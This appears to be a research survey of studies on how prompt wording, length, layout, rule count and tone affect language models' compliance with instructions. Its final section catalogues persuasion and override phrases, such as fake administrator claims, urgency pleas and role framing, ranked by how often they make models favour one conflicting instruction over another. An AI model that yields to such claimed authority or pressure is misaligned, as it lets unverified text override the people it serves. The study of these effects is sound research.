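These controls are not a full factorial design, which would include every combination of the properties of interest. Crossing short and long, early and late number, and affirmative and negative, for example, would give eight wordings, and each property could vary while the others stayed fixed. Here the late number appears only in a long sentence with "should", so the controls can't separate the effects of number position, length and "should". The five annotators also did not judge the two controls, though both seem hard to misread.

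The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the plain rule 80.7 per cent of the time, but only 35.7 per cent when the number came last. Its highest score, 83.0 per cent, came with the "avoid" wording that lowered most other models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, scored between 59 and 63 per cent on all three affirmative versions. If models were picking up a convention that English speakers share, their scores should move in roughly the same direction. Quirks of each model's training seem a likelier cause.

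### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Zhan and colleagues ran smaller experiments on other rules, each with a positive, a "do not" and an "avoid" wording. In one, six models had to use a given keyword exactly once. They complied 77.4 per cent of the time with the positive wording, 55.3 per cent with "do not" and 44.3 per cent with "avoid". GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3 to 9.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 88.0 to 91.0. The usual failure was to leave the keyword out, as if the model had taken the prohibition to cover the word itself. Such a misreading would explain the failure without assuming that the model drew any conclusion about how much the writer cares.

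When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the same six models scored 89.4, 85.8 and 80.6 per cent. The 3.6-point loss under "do not" could be chance, since its interval runs from a 10.6-point loss to a 1.2-point gain. An easier rule limits how much wording can matter, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still had a gap of 24 points.

The effect seemed to reverse for a rule about structure, mostly because of one model. The rule required valid JSON, a standard data format, with exactly the requested fields and no text around it. Average compliance was 13.1 per cent with the positive wording, 16.1 with "do not" and 20.6 with "avoid". GPT-4o mini accounts for nearly all of this rise, going from 7 per cent with the positive wording to 55 with "avoid". The average of the other five models barely changed, at 14.3, 13.6 and 13.7 per cent, and both Claude models scored zero throughout. In published examples,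 Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini put well-formed JSON inside code-block marks, which the strict checker rejects. The reversal therefore mostly reflects GPT-4o mini's tendency to add those marks, and is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

Wording can also change which model scores best. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under the plain rule for exact counts, with 80.7 per cent, but fell to fifth under "Use no word count except N", with 24.0 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led under that second wording with 41.7 per cent. Excluding ties, 24.1 per cent of model pairs swapped order between the two wordings. The least disruptive of the five alternatives in the second set swapped 7.4 per cent. A benchmark that words each rule in only one way therefore ranks models partly by how well that wording suits them.

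### A dip at middling lengths

Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, varied prompt length over a much wider range. Nine models explained eight concepts, such as recursion and photosynthesis, in answers meant to be exactly 35 words long. The prompts had about 2, 13, 27, 69 or 135 words. Three other models graded compliance from 0 to 10. The average score was 8.12 for the shortest prompts, 6.54 for the 27-word prompts and 8.03 for the longest. This dip in the middle appeared in 70 of the 72 combinations of model and concept.

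Baxi argues that a 27-word prompt has enough subject matter to invite a long explanation, while the rule is easy to overlook. The longest prompts state the rule explicitly and repeat it. This explanation resembles the attention-dilution account, although a simple version of that account would predict a steady decline as prompts grow, not a recovery at 135 words.

The prompts differed in content as well as length. The longest contained background, examples and formatting instructions, and a language model produced the shorter ones by cutting these. If the rule appears several times in one prompt and once in another, repetition alone could account for the difference. The comparison fails for the shortest prompts, because two words are enough to name "natural selection" but not to ask for an explanation of it in exactly 35 words. The model never received the rule in those prompts, so their high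 scores can't reflect obedience to it and may simply mean that very short prompts get short answers.

The scores are hard to trust. An answer within three words of the target gets 8 or 9, so an average of 8 doesn't mean that 80% of answers complied. A follow-up experiment returned to the 27-word prompts and removed phrases from the system prompt that encouraged "comprehensive" and "detailed" answers. Before the change, scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't match the earlier 6.54 out of 10. After the change, GPT-5's reported average is 1.00, but one of the eight answers behind it has 24 words and should have scored 4 or 5 out of 10.

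At most, the follow-up shows that a request for a comprehensive answer competes with a 35-word limit. That conflict between instructions would exist in prompts of any length. A better-controlled study would lengthen only the rule, as in the WISE control, while keeping fixed the background, the examples and the number of times the rule is stated. It would also use a program to count the words.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tests rules about how a model should write code, gives some evidence that brevity need not matter. Models followed rules that matched their usual habits over 99 per cent of the time, and did about 9 points worse when a rule went against those habits. This drop was the same however the prompt encoded the rule. Following a rule against habit is a fair test of how strictly a model treats it, so this result is mild evidence against the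 idea that stating a rule more fully makes a model take it more seriously.

### Could the scoring be at fault?

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested older models with smaller changes in form. The study kept the wording of each prompt the same and changed details such as colons, spaces and capital letters in its labels. The models saw a few worked examples and then classified a new item. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent. Such extremes were rare, but with only ten formats per task, the median difference in accuracy between the best and the worst was 7.5 percentage points. Larger models and instruction-tuned models still showed large differences.

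These experiments measured whether answers were correct, not whether models complied with a rule, and the models, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. The results still pose a problem for the pragmatic account as a general theory of sensitivity to form, because people don't leave out a colon to express what they want, and formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

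Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, object that much of this sensitivity comes from crude scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options, or search its reply for a fixed pattern. If a new prompt leads the model to word a correct answer differently, the score falls. They tried twelve templates on seven models and six benchmarks, and scored the answers both with these methods and with a language model as judge. For Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points with the older scoring and half a point with the judge. The judge also made the rankings of four models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between them from 0.30 to 0.92.

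The judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators. In the same annotations, all twelve templates led to the same verdict for 73 per cent of the questions. For the other 27 per cent, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The average can remain stable despite these changes because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A checker may miss a right answer that is phrased differently, but a program can count whether an output has exactly eight words. Hua and colleagues themselves found that on mathematics problems, where a well-built checker recognises equivalent expressions, scores were already about as stable as with a judge. For the exact-count results, the remaining worry is that a wording might prompt the model to add an introduction to an otherwise compliant answer. Zhan and colleagues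 found openings such as "Here is" in fewer than 0.4 per cent of outputs under every wording in the second set, so the drops of 12 to 30 points there are real changes in compliance. The objection is stronger for the JSON result, because a checker that ignored the code marks might well have found little difference between the wordings.

### Rephrasing a whole benchmark

The WISE tasks are short and use only a few kinds of rule. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of instructions by extending all 541 prompts of IFEval. The extended version, IFEval++, adds nine related prompts to each original. Three rephrase it, three add another rule that doesn't conflict with it, and three change the target or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". One language model wrote the new prompts,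 and another screened them using the checkers' code. In trials, the screening model caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

Only the rephrasings are matched variants, because the changed targets alter the content and the added rules introduce the separate effect of surrounding instructions. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models and counted a case as a success only if the model passed every prompt in the group. They call this measure reliable@k, where k is the number of prompts.

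| Model | Original prompt (%) | Original and three rephrasings (%) | All ten prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 78.4 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 22.2 |

GPT-5's headline fall from 95.9 to 78.4 comes mostly from prompts that do more than reword the rule. Rephrasing alone lowers the score to 90.4. That drop doesn't show that some wordings work better than others, because passing four tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 failed any prompt at random 4.1 per cent of the time, it would pass all four in only 84.6 per cent of cases. It did better because its failures tend to fall on the same cases. Even with this result, all four wordings could have had the same compliance rate. The measure helps show whether a model is reliable, but it doesn't identify a wording that models follow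 less well.

Dong and colleagues also have evidence on familiarity. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model, so wording that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity. In two models, a prompt's perplexity was almost useless for predicting whether the model would follow it, scoring 0.50 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That counts against the simplest version of the account. But the 1,200 prompts for each model mixed easy and hard rules, and differences in difficulty could have hidden an effect of phrasing. Comparing perplexity within sets of matched variants would be a fairer test.

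### Training on one phrasing

The most direct evidence for familiarity comes from changing what a model is trained on. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write tunes that followed rules on matters such as key, metre and length, and used a program to check the results. They trained one version on a single wording of each rule and another, for the same number of steps, on prompts drawn from three wordings. They then tested both versions on 400 problems, in the original wording and in a new one that neither had been trained on. For example, "The tune must be in A minor" became "Compose the melody in the key of A minor".

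The version trained on one wording satisfied all the rules in 90.0 per cent of the original problems but only 77.7 per cent of the reworded ones. Of the 400 pairs, it solved only the original problem in 54 and only the reworded one in 5. The version trained on three wordings scored 81.5 and 79.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The familiarity account predicts this result, but the pragmatic account and simple dilution do not, because the imagined writer and the test prompts were the same for both versions.

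Training on one wording doesn't always have this effect. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, lost only 2.3 points after the same single-wording training, and that drop could be chance. The version trained on three wordings did 8.5 points worse on the original phrasing and only 2 points better on the reworded problems, so its wording gap shrank mainly because its best score fell.

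## Varying layout, numbering and the number of rules

Most prompts that developers write contain many rules. A long prompt usually has more rules than a short one and more text around each rule, and its writer has probably organised it with headings and lists. If compliance drops when a prompt grows from ten rules to forty, any of these changes could be the cause.

### Separating the three

A tester can separate them with four prompts that all contain the same ten rules.

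| Prompt | Rules | Other text | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | None | List |
| B | 10 | Enough background to match the length of C | List |
| C | 40 | None | List |
| D | 40 | None | One paragraph |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of more text, B with C the effect of more rules at the same length, and C with D the effect of layout. The tester should score only the ten shared rules, because the 30 extra ones may be easier or harder. The extra rules also must not make the shared ones harder to satisfy, for example by using up the answer's word limit. Few studies meet all these conditions.

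Changing the layout of a text also changes its length. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, wrote the same facts in four layouts and counted the tokens. Compared with plain lines of text, prose took 22 per cent more tokens, markdown (a simple notation for headings, bullets and bold type) 26 per cent more, and a table 37 per cent more.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, goes furthest in isolating the number of rules. The model receives a text of meaningless words and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another, so the rules are about equally hard and none can conflict. Kutomanov counts every place where a rule applies as a separate trial, and can therefore estimate the separate effects of text length, the number of rules and a rule's place in the list. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 rules with 95 per cent of the replacements correct.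 The figure fell to about 18 when every word needed replacing, so the amount of work the rules create matters as well as their number. Replacing nonsense words is very different from following ordinary instructions, though, and Kutomanov tested only one model.

### How compliance falls as rules accumulate

As with IFEval, results for long rule lists can be scored by individual rule or by whole answer. As the list grows, the share of answers that satisfy every rule falls much faster than the share of individual rules satisfied, and it falls even if the model follows each rule as often as before. A model that follows each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, satisfies all of them in 60 per cent of answers when there are ten rules and in fewer than 2 per cent when there are 80.

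*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on prompts with one to twelve rules, and used programs to check the answers. With one rule, the models followed it 72 per cent of the time on average. Each added rule cut the average rate for individual rules to about 92 per cent of its previous level. With eight rules the rate was 41 per cent, and only 5.7 per cent of answers satisfied all eight. GPT-5.5 did best and still satisfied every rule in at least half its answers when given six, but twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

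The prompts with more rules did not contain harder ones, and the program that built them rejected combinations that no answer could satisfy. The decline therefore seems to come from the added rules. The extra text seems an unlikely cause, since eleven more rules lengthen a prompt by at most a few hundred words. Compliance fell twice as fast for rules about structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, as for rules about particular words. If compliance fell only because each rule made up a smaller share of the prompt, it should have fallen about equally for both kinds. A more likely explanation is that some rules require the model to keep track of something throughout the answer, and it can track only a limited amount.

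IFScale, a benchmark from 2025, gives models up to 500 rules, each naming a word that must appear in a business report. In *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) re-scored its 5,993 reports from 24 model configurations and dropped 52 in which the model had pasted in the word list. With ten rules, every configuration followed between 92 and 100 per cent of them. With 500, the figure ranged from 6.7 per cent for Llama 4 Scout to 68.9 per cent for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with high reasoning. These models are now more than a year old, so the exact percentages matter less than how compliance declines as rules are added.

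Under simple dilution, rules share a fixed amount of attention equally, and compliance with each rule is proportional to its share. Doubling a long list should then halve the compliance with each rule, and the total number of rules followed should stop growing. This type of curve fit best for only four of the 24 configurations, all of them weak. The stronger models' compliance declined in other ways, often in nearly a straight line, and they kept following more rules in total as the list grew. Some of the decline may also come from the difficulty of writing a report that must contain 500 given words.

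*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang et al., 2026) used rules closer to those of a real business. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. Each prompt has 1 to 20 rules from a set of 21, such as keeping paragraphs short or avoiding certain keywords, and each rule appears about equally often in lists of every length. Across seven models, compliance fluctuated when prompts had between 7 and 15 rules, and for nearly all the models it clearly dropped when there were more than 15.

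That drop could come from conflicts between the rules. For example, one rule requires the answer to begin with a set marker, while another requires the whole answer to be in JSON. Qwen3 tended to follow one of these and break the other. Any given pair of rules appears together in about 5 per cent of five-rule prompts, but in half of the 15-rule prompts and 90 per cent of the 20-rule ones. A 20-rule prompt therefore contains nearly every possible conflict, and a model can fail on it without having lost track of any of the rules.

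Scoring is another concern with long lists. MOSAIC uses a language model to judge its less mechanical rules, which agreed with human annotators about 82 per cent of the time. Kutomanov cites an earlier experiment with ten rules per prompt, in which a judge model passed 65.7 per cent of answers but a program passed only 21.3 per cent.

### Does a rule's place in the list matter?

MOSAIC appears to show that a rule's position in the list affects compliance. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start more often, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. But Purpura and colleagues average each position over all prompts with enough rules to include it. The figure for first place covers all 4,000 prompts, including those with a single rule, while the figure for 20th place covers only about 200 prompts, all with 20 rules. If compliance falls with the number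 of rules, early positions will score higher even when position has no effect. The advantage of early rules may therefore be an artefact, but the advantage of later rules is harder to dismiss because this bias works against it. Comparing positions only within lists of the same length would remove the problem.

A rule's position may matter only in very long lists. Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt and found that, in lists of up to twelve, position had almost no relation to compliance. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed rules in the first fifth of an 800-rule file about twice as often as the rest.

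### Four layouts and two placements

Eliav varied layout and the number of rules together in the first experiment of the benchmark VeyraBench. Five models wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same: a word count range, a number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The same rules appeared as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. Each combination ran 20 times per model, and a program checked every rule.

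The first results column in the table below shows the share of essays that satisfied every rule. The other two show differences in the share of individual rules followed.

| Model | All rules met with 10, 20, 40 and 80 rules (%) | Markdown minus plain text, range over all list lengths (points) | User message minus system prompt, 160 rules (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8, 75.0, 23.8, 0 | −1.2 to +1.2 | No clear difference |
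| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0, 59.4, 11.9, 0 | −0.3 to +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9, 82.5, 31.2, 1.9 | −1.7 to +5.1 | −8.7 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8, 35.0, 9.4, 0.6 | −1.0 to +2.3 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5, 45.0, 10.0, 0 | −4.8 to +0.3 | +5.1 |

With 80 rules, only four of the 800 essays satisfied every rule, and with 120 or 160 none did. Eliav emphasises that this happened with every layout, but it is weak evidence about layout, because the share of essays satisfying every rule would be near zero for almost any list of 80. Even if one layout raised compliance with each rule from 90 to 95 per cent, essays that met all 80 would still be very rare.

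The figures for individual rules are more informative, and they show no reliable advantage for markdown. For most models, markdown and plain text differed by a point or two, and which did better changed as the list grew. Qwen 35B was the exception. It did better with plain text at every length above ten rules, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. Converting a plain rule list to markdown is therefore unlikely to help much.

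The largest effect of layout appeared with 80 rules, where Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance was 10.7 percentage points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, and 15 points lower when they were in a table. Many of the failed outputs contained no essay, only the end of what seemed to be the model's private check of the rules. The layout somehow triggered this malfunction, which doesn't suggest that the model treated rules in a table as less important.

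For several models, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message made more difference than markdown did, but it helped some models and hurt others. Some difference would be reasonable, because a rule's placement can carry information about who wrote it. But if models were responding to that information, most of them should follow the rules better in the same placement. Some of the smaller differences may be chance. Eliav's error margins appear to treat the 160 checks in an essay as independent, although one badly written essay can break many rules at once. With only 80 essays per model in each placement, the 1.8-point difference for Qwen 27B is weak evidence that placement affects that model.

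### One rule in a growing file

None of these experiments adds ordinary text while keeping the rules fixed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) comes closest. It tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which starts each session by reading CLAUDE.md, a file where developers keep a project's conventions. The file included a rule to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system, and a program checked each function for the comment. Without the file, the agent did not write the comment in any of 1,669 functions, so its appearance when the file was present shows that the agent was following the rule.

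McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, which produced 16,050 functions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web project. McMillan varied the length of the configuration file, the position of the rule within it, the number of configuration files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. The lines added to lengthen the file imitated the usual contents of configuration files.

| What varied | Compliance (%) | p-value | Bayes factor | Power to detect a 10-point change (%) |
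|---|---|---|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 | 0.16 | 0.096 | 70 |
| Position: top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 | 0.83 | Not given | 99 |
| Number of files: one, two, four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 | 0.19 | Not given | 82 |
| Contradiction: absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 | 0.76 | 0.053 | 99 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the factor had no effect. None of the p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold, and no combination of two factors showed an effect either. A high p-value alone is weak evidence that a factor has no effect, because a small study can easily miss a real one. *Power* is the probability that the study would detect an effect of a given size. The study had 70 per cent power to detect a 10-point change in compliance from file length, and at least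 98 per cent power to detect a 15-point change from any of the factors.

A *Bayes factor* measures how many times as probable the data are under one hypothesis as under another. The data were about ten times as probable if file length had no effect as if it had one, and the same ratio for the contradiction was about 19. These ratios depend on the effect size assumed under the alternative hypothesis. McMillan tried several assumptions, and the data were still at least four times as probable if there was no effect. The factor for file length seems to test only for a steady rise or fall, so it does not show whether the low score for the 25-line file was due to chance.

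The results for position and the number of files are inconclusive. Compliance was 5.9 points lower at the bottom of the file than at the top, with a margin of error of 5.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a drop of nearly 12 points. McMillan argues that this margin rules out effects larger than about 6 points, but the margin extends in both directions from the measured difference. The 6-point drop with four files is inconclusive for the same reason.

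The contradiction had no effect, perhaps because it was indirect. The second file told the agent to keep function bodies clean, with no comments except documentation. The rule about the audit comment was more specific and gave a reason, so a sensible programmer might well treat it as an exception to the general style rule. A direct order not to write "// @tracked" might have had a different result.

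### What this does to the dilution account

Compliance did not fall when the configuration file grew from 25 lines to 500, although at around 65 per cent it had plenty of room to. If compliance depended on a rule's share of the file, it should have fallen sharply, so this is good evidence against the crudest version of the account.

The evidence against a more careful version is weaker. The agent also reads its task, its standing instructions and the project's source code. If those came to 20,000 tokens, adding a 500-line file of perhaps 5,000 tokens would reduce the rule's share of the context by only about a fifth, and attention scores could easily make up for that.

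Together with Vasileva's results, the null result suggests that extra demands reduce compliance more than extra text does. Eleven more rules cut compliance with individual rules by more than half in Vasileva's study, while 475 more lines had no detectable effect here. The models and rules were different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the version of dilution in which instructions compete mainly with one another. The extra lines in a configuration file probably include some conventions, but few of them concern the first line of a function.

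Liu and colleagues tested much larger files, built from up to 3,200 instructions taken from real projects and rewritten so that most required particular words in a reply. They measured compliance with the relevant rules from a 40-rule file as the file grew to 3,200 rules, or more than 100,000 tokens. Compliance fell from 91 to 5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 27 to 5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The drop is not clear evidence of dilution, because the number of relevant rules also grew, to about 853. Two thirds of the rewritten rules required a word once, and the rest required it two or three times. Satisfying all the relevant rules would take at least 1,100 required words in a reply of 900 to 1,200 words, so a model could not have complied fully however much attention it gave them. Adding only rules that were irrelevant to the reply would make the comparison much cleaner.

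### Compliance within a session

Within a session, McMillan attributes the largest effect on compliance to how much code the agent had already written. With each additional function, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 per cent (an odds ratio of 0.944). At that rate, 65 per cent compliance would fall to about 51 per cent after ten more functions. The odds also fell in a second, larger project and with Claude Opus 4.6.

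Simple dilution can explain only part of this decline. If the text the agent writes competes with the rule, compliance should keep falling as the context grows. But the decline was steep when the agent built an analytics dashboard (an odds ratio of 0.831), slight when it reworked a sidebar (0.955), and absent on average when it added a login system (1.005). In the login task, compliance for one type of file fell from 90 to 55 per cent and then recovered to 84 per cent, even though the context kept growing.

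The functions that the agent writes late in a session also differ from the early ones. Compliance stayed high throughout in files for whole pages, but fell in files for smaller components in two of the tasks. In sessions with at least one omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at the fourth function, and still wrote it in 55 per cent of the functions after that. This looks more like inconsistency than a rule gradually losing its effect. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and treats it as a hypothesis that a new experiment would need to confirm.

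The task affected compliance more than anything in the configuration file did. Compliance was 71.3 per cent for the dashboard and 45.1 per cent for the sidebar, although both involved a similar number of functions. A team that measures how well an agent follows its conventions on one kind of task can't assume the same rate for another.

### A reminder that changed too much

Some developers deal with forgotten rules by repeating them. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) took 90 prompts from IFEval, each with a writing task and a formatting rule, and added a second task, such as a trivia question, some arithmetic or an article to summarise. Three models followed the rules 86 to 89 per cent of the time without the second task and 67 to 88 per cent of the time with it. When the prompt also included an emphasised reminder, compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent, often higher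 than without the second task.

The reminder version restates the rule in a standard sentence, puts it first under a heading in capitals, and ends by asking the model to follow all the formatting instructions. It also drops the original writing task, so the model has one task instead of two. When the remaining task is a trivia question, the model's answers average 248 tokens instead of 558. Mittal acknowledges that the study did not test the changes to the rule separately, but the missing task may matter more than any of them.

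Removing that task also changes what the rule means. One prompt asks for a rap song about Alexander the Great that ends with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. One model ended the song with "Peace!" and went on to write the summary. The checker marked this as a failure, but the rule was about the song, and most people would say the model followed it. When the song is the only task, the rule can't apply to anything else. So the two versions are not matched variants, and part of what Mittal calls forgetting may be a reasonable interpretation of the prompt.

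A second experiment in the same paper tested the closing reminder alone. The prompts contained one, two, three or five rules and up to three arithmetic problems, with or without a final sentence asking the model to follow the formatting instructions. The reminder raised the share of answers that met every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. With ten prompts per condition, gains this small could be due to chance, and in some conditions the reminder lowered compliance by 20 points or more. Most of the recovery in the main experiment must therefore have come from something other than the reminder.

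Repeating the rules may work better than referring back to them. Kutomanov describes a benchmark of long conversations about images, in which users introduce requirements one by one. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The model then no longer had to find the rules among 20 turns of conversation, which helps whether or not the repetition is evidence of the user's priorities.

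### Numbered rules

No published experiment appears to have compared numbered rules with bulleted or unmarked ones while keeping everything else the same. VeyraBench tested four layouts, but Eliav does not describe any of them as numbered. Removing markdown altogether made little difference to most models in VeyraBench, though, so swapping bullets for numbers seems unlikely to have a large effect.

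*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) reports that adding numbers to 20 multiple-choice questions improved the performance of every model tested. The paper suggests that the models had seen such questions with numbers in training, which is the familiarity account. But 20 questions is a very small sample, and picking a correct answer is different from following a rule. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a system for building agents from small models, states that turning paragraphs of instructions into bullet points significantly improves compliance. Its conversion also shortens the instructions and reduces each one to a verb and its object, so any improvement could come from the new wording.

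A proper test would use the same sentences in the same order, each on its own line, and change only whether they start with a number, a dash or nothing. The rules should have no natural order, because numbers can suggest a sequence of steps, which would change the content. With numbers, a model can also see how many rules there are, which could help it check that it has covered them all. Putting the numbers in a random order would keep the digits but remove most of that benefit.

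The test should also avoid rules about the layout of the answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that the style of a prompt can influence the style of the response, and that removing markdown from the prompt can reduce markdown in the output. If a numbered list includes a rule to write in flowing prose, the model might break that rule by imitating the list. That would be an effect of form, but it would not show how seriously the model takes numbered rules.

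Anthropic recommends numbered lists or bullet points for sequential steps "when the order or completeness of steps matters", but it doesn't distinguish between the two formats and cites no measurements. The advice is reasonable for a recipe or a deployment procedure, where numbering makes the order clear. There is so far no evidence that numbering helps with a set of unrelated rules, such as a word limit and a banned phrase.

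## Varying tone, emphasis and words of obligation

Capitals, pleas and words such as "must" often reveal more about how much a writer cares about a rule than numbering and layout do, which usually reveal little. So if models infer what the writer wants from the form of an instruction, the effect should be easiest to find by varying tone and emphasis.

### Why an easy rule can't show the effect of tone

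Suppose a model uses bullet points in 99 of 100 answers when a user asks for them without emphasis. An urgent request can then raise compliance by at most one percentage point, a limit called a *ceiling effect*. A tester with a few hundred outputs could not distinguish that increase from chance.

Harder rules don't improve the test if models break them because they lack the ability to follow them. In the WISE experiments, models often missed an exact word count, and "never" gained only 2 points over "do not". A model that miscounts its words may do so just as often when the user sounds insistent. A good test needs rules that the model can easily follow but has some reason to break.

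Geng and colleagues supply that reason by adding a second instruction that contradicts the first. One of their 50 pairs asks for a summary of the benefits of renewable energy, with one instruction requiring only bullet points and the other a single paragraph without bullet points. Another pair asks for a paragraph arguing that remote work clearly improves team productivity and one arguing that it clearly reduces it. Each instruction is easy to follow alone, but no answer can fully satisfy both. All the requests are harmless, because a model's safety training could determine how it responds to harmful ones.

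The tester then puts a short phrase, such as "In crisis mode - need help right now with:", in front of one of the two instructions. A separate model classifies each answer as following only the instruction with the phrase, only the other one, both or neither. Geng and colleagues checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with all of them.

The phrase always goes with the second instruction, and every pair of instructions appears in both orders. In a preliminary run, phrases in front of the first instruction made much less difference, and models attempted both tasks in more than 60 per cent of those cases. The results therefore show the effect of a phrase on the later of two instructions, and its effect on the earlier one would probably be smaller.

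### The effect of meaningless text

The full experiment used 400 phrases of 3 to 19 words and five models with public weights (Kimi-K2, two Qwen3 models and two Mistral models). As a control, Geng and colleagues replaced the phrases with ten strings of *lorem ipsum*, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler, of similar length. The table averages the five models and leaves out the few answers that followed neither instruction.

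| Text before the second instruction | Only the second followed (%) | Only the first followed (%) | Both attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 9.0 | 87.2 |
| Nonsense | 26.3 | 30.3 | 42.3 |
| One of the 400 phrases | 46.9 | 23.2 | 28.6 |

Without any added text, the models nearly always tried to do both tasks. Adding a meaningful phrase raised the share of answers that followed only the second instruction by 43 points, but adding nonsense raised it by 22.5. Only the remaining 20.6 points can come from what the phrases mean. Without the nonsense control, a study would have overestimated the effect of tone by about a factor of two.

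Nonsense phrases made the models follow just one instruction more often, but on average didn't favour either instruction. Of the answers that followed just one, 46 per cent followed the second when the phrase was nonsense and 67 per cent when it was meaningful. The models differed widely. The share rose from 31 to 65 per cent for Kimi-K2, but only from 76 to 83 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The Qwen models sometimes used the nonsense as a heading in their answers, so they may have taken it as part of the second task.

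The models may have reacted to the oddness of finding nonsense in a prompt. A further control would be an ordinary phrase with no social meaning, such as "The other instruction is:". If that phrase had no more effect than nonsense, it would be clearer that the extra 20.6 points came from social cues such as pleas and claims of authority.

### The strongest and weakest phrases

Geng and colleagues sorted the phrases into 13 strategies, with about 30 phrases in each. The table shows how often models followed only the instruction with the phrase.

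| Strategy | Example | Average (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | "I've been patient and understanding with you. Please help me now with:" | 63.2 | 42.0–80.1 |
| Claimed status | "As your system administrator, I'm adjusting the settings for this request." | 62.1 | 34.1–79.5 |
| Direct override | "Make this the sole focus right now:" | 56.9 | 27.5–75.1 |
| Distress and urgency | "In crisis mode - need help right now with:" | 51.9 | 24.1–70.4 |
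| Rapport | "We've developed such a good working dynamic. Help me with:" | 51.6 | 23.8–74.9 |
| Fictional role | "You are a dutiful character in this story that will:" | 46.7 | 31.6–63.7 |
| Endorsement by an authority | "This request has executive sponsorship. Please proceed with:" | 44.9 | 20.5–67.7 |
| Guilt | "Refusing would be ethically problematic. Please:" | 41.7 | 25.8–54.4 |
| Legitimate purpose | "I'm developing training materials for AI literacy." | 40.3 | 30.1–54.6 |
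| Consistency | "Consistency is important. You've helped before, so please:" | 38.6 | 24.0–55.6 |
| Appeal to virtue | "This is about doing the right thing and helping someone." | 37.7 | 21.6–53.7 |
| Social proof | "Most AI assistants I've tested have been able to do this task." | 26.1 | 13.8–45.5 |
| Hypothetical | "In a theoretical framework, how would you approach:" | 25.2 | 16.2–37.7 |
| Nonsense (control) | | 26.3 | 12.0–42.1 |

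The two weakest strategies did no better than nonsense on average. Individual phrases varied even more. The ten best won 74 to 85 per cent of the time and the ten worst less than 11 per cent, so some phrases made models less likely to follow the instruction they introduced.

The ranking of strategies was similar across models. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.84 for all five models and 0.92 without Mistral-7B, the smallest. Among the WISE models, by contrast, the most effective wording of a word limit often differed. The pragmatic account predicts similar rankings, since all the models could have learned the same human conventions about urgency and rank. The familiarity account can also explain them, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

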